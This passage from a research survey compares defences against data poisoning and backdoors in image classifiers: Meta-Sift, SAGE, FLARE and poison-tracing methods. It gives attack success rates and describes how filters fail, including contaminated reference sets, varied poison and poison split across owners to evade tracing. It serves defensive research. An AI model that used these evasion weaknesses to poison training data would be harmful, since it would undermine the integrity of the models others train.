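Some filters, such as SCAn and CCA-UD, compare the suspect data with a small set of images verified as clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how five other defences that rely on a reference set perform when that set contains poisoned images. One detector looks for traces of poison in an image's frequency patterns. With 100 clean reference images, it found 99.95% of the poison. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it found 3.11%, far less than the 50% expected from deleting images at random.

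The other defences also became much weaker. I-BAU, which repairs a network that has already learned a backdoor, reduced the attack success rate to 12.6% with 1,000 clean reference images, but the rate was 81.8% when eight of those images were poisoned.

Random selection often produces a contaminated reference set. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. At 0.01%, the chance is only 1%. But if the defence requires reference images from every class, and an attacker supplied a third of the images in one class, the sample from that class will almost certainly include some of the attacker's images.

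Human inspection does not reliably catch poisoned images. When Zeng and colleagues had people inspect such images, they were good at spotting changed labels, though they still missed many. They did little better than chance on poison that alters an image slightly and leaves its label correct. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 48 professional annotators and 16 attacks, in which the inspectors missed over 86% of this kind of poison. At that rate, inspecting a sample of 100 images from a dataset with 1% poison would reduce the chance that the sample contains poison only from 63% to about 58%.

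Meta-Sift, proposed by Zeng and colleagues, finds a clean reference set automatically. It searches for a way to split the dataset so that a network trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. The reasoning, similar to that of Jin and colleagues, is that a network trained on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones. Trying every split is impossible, so the program gives each image a weight between the two parts and adjusts the weights gradually. It repeats this on slightly altered copies of the images and combines the results.

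Selecting a clean reference set is easier than removing all the poison, because the set can be less than 1% of the dataset and the program can leave out any doubtful image. Zeng and colleagues report that the selected images were entirely clean under a wide range of attacks. When Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift to discard the 1,000 most suspicious images from CIFAR-10, the discarded images included at most about 105 of the 500 poisoned ones. The method may therefore be much better at finding clean images than at finding poison.

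### SAGE

Han and colleagues argue that careful inspection will also find some poisoned images, and that these are more informative than clean ones. A clean reference set shows only what normal images look like, so a filter has to treat anything unusual as suspect. With a few confirmed poisoned images, the filter can search for similar ones.

The SAGE method uses very few verified images. For CIFAR-10, the standard set has 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images from the class the attacker altered. A classifier trained on so few images would fit only those images, so SAGE learns what makes images similar from CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 other classes.

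During this training, each batch consists of four groups with two images from every class. The groups take turns as the reference, and the network predicts the labels of the other images from their similarity to the reference group. The network therefore learns to place images of the same class close together in a 256-dimensional space.

To filter a dataset, SAGE keeps this network fixed and compares each image i with the verified images j:

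ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much extra weight the most similar images get. The program removes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

Two poisoned images can outweigh 20 clean ones only if they are clearly more similar to the image in question. If the two poisoned images share one similarity to it and the 20 clean images share another, the first must exceed the second by at least ln(10)/τ. The paper's appendix lists τ as about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another, for apparently the same settings. The minimum gap is 0.18 with the higher value and 0.66 with the lower, so anyone reproducing the method needs to know which is correct.

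### SAGE against attacks without a trigger

Han and colleagues tested seven clean-label attacks. Three of them, feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, use no trigger and target a single test image. Peri and colleagues also used feature collision to test Deep k-NN. Bullseye polytope resembles the convex polytope attack but puts the target near the centre of the poisoned images. Gradient matching alters images so that training on them moves the network's weights in the direction that would misclassify the target. Each attack poisoned 500 images, 1% of CIFAR-10, at three strengths of alteration.

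The table gives averages over 20 trials at the middle strength. EPIC, one of the rival filters, groups images by the changes they would make to the network's weights and drops isolated images during training.

| | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without a filter | 25% | 100% | 95% |
| Attack success with SAGE | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| SAGE: poisoned, clean images removed | 497, 272 | 496, 336 | 480, 417 |
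| EPIC: poisoned, clean images removed | 454, 8,736 | 481, 8,756 | 60, 20,115 |
| Deep k-NN: poisoned, clean images removed | 85, 188 | 176, 188 | 39, 186 |

At every strength, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed less than 2% of the dataset. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. EPIC found nearly as many in two of the attacks but discarded about 18% of the dataset. Deep k-NN did poorly, unlike in its earlier tests, which used a network trained only on clean data.

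The attack success rates for gradient matching are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the attack's success fell from 95% to 10% and the network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Removing 225 of 50,000 images should not cause either drop. Something else about training after filtering probably weakened both the attack and the network, so the number of poisoned images found is better evidence for SAGE here than the attack success rate.

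SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where Han and colleagues tested only the bullseye polytope attack. SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% (six of 20 trials) to 10% (two of 20).

### SAGE against backdoors

The remaining four attacks use a trigger. In Narcissus, the attacker computes a faint pattern that a network strongly associates with the target class. Wicked Oddities uses an existing trigger but picks the images where it will be most effective, and Han and colleagues tested it with three triggers. Each attack poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. The table gives the attack success rate after each filter.

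| Attack | No filter | SAGE | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended picture | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, striped pattern | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

SAGE was the only one of these filters that reduced every attack substantially and kept the network useful, but the attacks still worked between a quarter and half of the time, which is a serious problem. FLARE combines information from all layers of the network, splits the dataset into two clusters and deletes the more stable one. It lowered the attack success rate further than SAGE in every case, but the retrained networks classified only 46% to 55% of clean images correctly, compared with 93% to 95% after SAGE.

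Activation Clustering had the best result in the table on Narcissus, ahead of SAGE, though the network's accuracy was 90.2% instead of 92.8%. Narcissus poison probably formed a distinct cluster because the pattern is so strongly tied to the target class. Activation Clustering had almost no effect on the other three attacks, even though all four were clean-label backdoors with the same share of poison.

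### The two poisoned images

SAGE also needs clean examples from every class. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of taking two per class, the filter removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. A random draw of 20 images misses any given class about 12% of the time. If the verified set contains two poisoned frogs but no clean ones, every ordinary frog looks more like the poison than like anything else in the set. At two per class, a dataset with WebVision's 1,000 classes would need 2,000 verified clean images.

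Finding the first poisoned images may take more work. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a person who recognises every poisoned image would have to check about 200 random images to find two. A person who misses 86% of them would have to check about 1,400, or about 143,000 if only 0.01% of the dataset is poisoned. Inspectors who do little better than chance would also label some clean images as poisoned. Han and colleagues assume that inspectors label images correctly and did not test the effect of mistakes.

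The filter also relies on the remaining poison resembling the verified examples. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would probably weaken the attack. Han and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work. A scraped dataset could also contain poison from several unconnected people, and two examples from one of them might not help find the others' poison.

### Tracing an attack to its images

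An attack that has already succeeded provides better evidence than a random inspection. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) start from a misclassified input and search for the training data responsible. Their system repeatedly clusters the training data and removes groups that the misclassification doesn't depend on, until only the suspected poison remains. Several of these researchers later made Nightshade.

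This removes the need for a rule about which cluster looks bad. A group of young gulls may be small and distant from the other gulls, but if the network would still misclassify a stop sign without them, the system can rule them out. Shan and colleagues report a precision (the share of traced items that are poison) above 98.4% and a recall (the removal rate) above 96.8% across all the attacks they tested. The system also withstood four methods designed to hide the source of an attack.

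Later work found limits to this kind of tracing, which often uses approximate unlearning. This method adjusts a trained network to behave as if it had never seen certain data, because retraining it for every group would take too long. *UTrace* (2024), which traces poison in networks trained jointly by several data owners, demonstrates attacks that escape this approach, including some not designed to do so. It also proves that full retraining can fail when two owners each supply enough poison for the attack to work without the other's. Removing either owner's data then leaves the attack intact, so both appear innocent.

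Researchers have since extended tracing to other settings. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) look for the participants who supplied the poison rather than for individual training examples. In *PIFC-CLD*, Abomakhleb (2026) uses clusters of image features to trace poisoned images.

Removing the traced images and retraining may not be enough. Schoepf (2024) points out in *Potion* that if some poisoned images remain undiscovered, the new network learns the same trigger from them. The paper's method instead aims to remove the trigger from the trained network when only part of the poison is known. The traced images could also serve as the verified poisoned examples that SAGE needs to search for the rest.

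Tracing can begin only after someone notices the attack. A backdoor that makes a model misclassify many images in the same way may attract attention, but an attack on one photograph causes a single mistake that looks like any other. For a scraped dataset, a successful trace also reveals the poisoned images' web addresses. The owner can then check everything else from the same domains, including images that no clustering method would have grouped with those already found.
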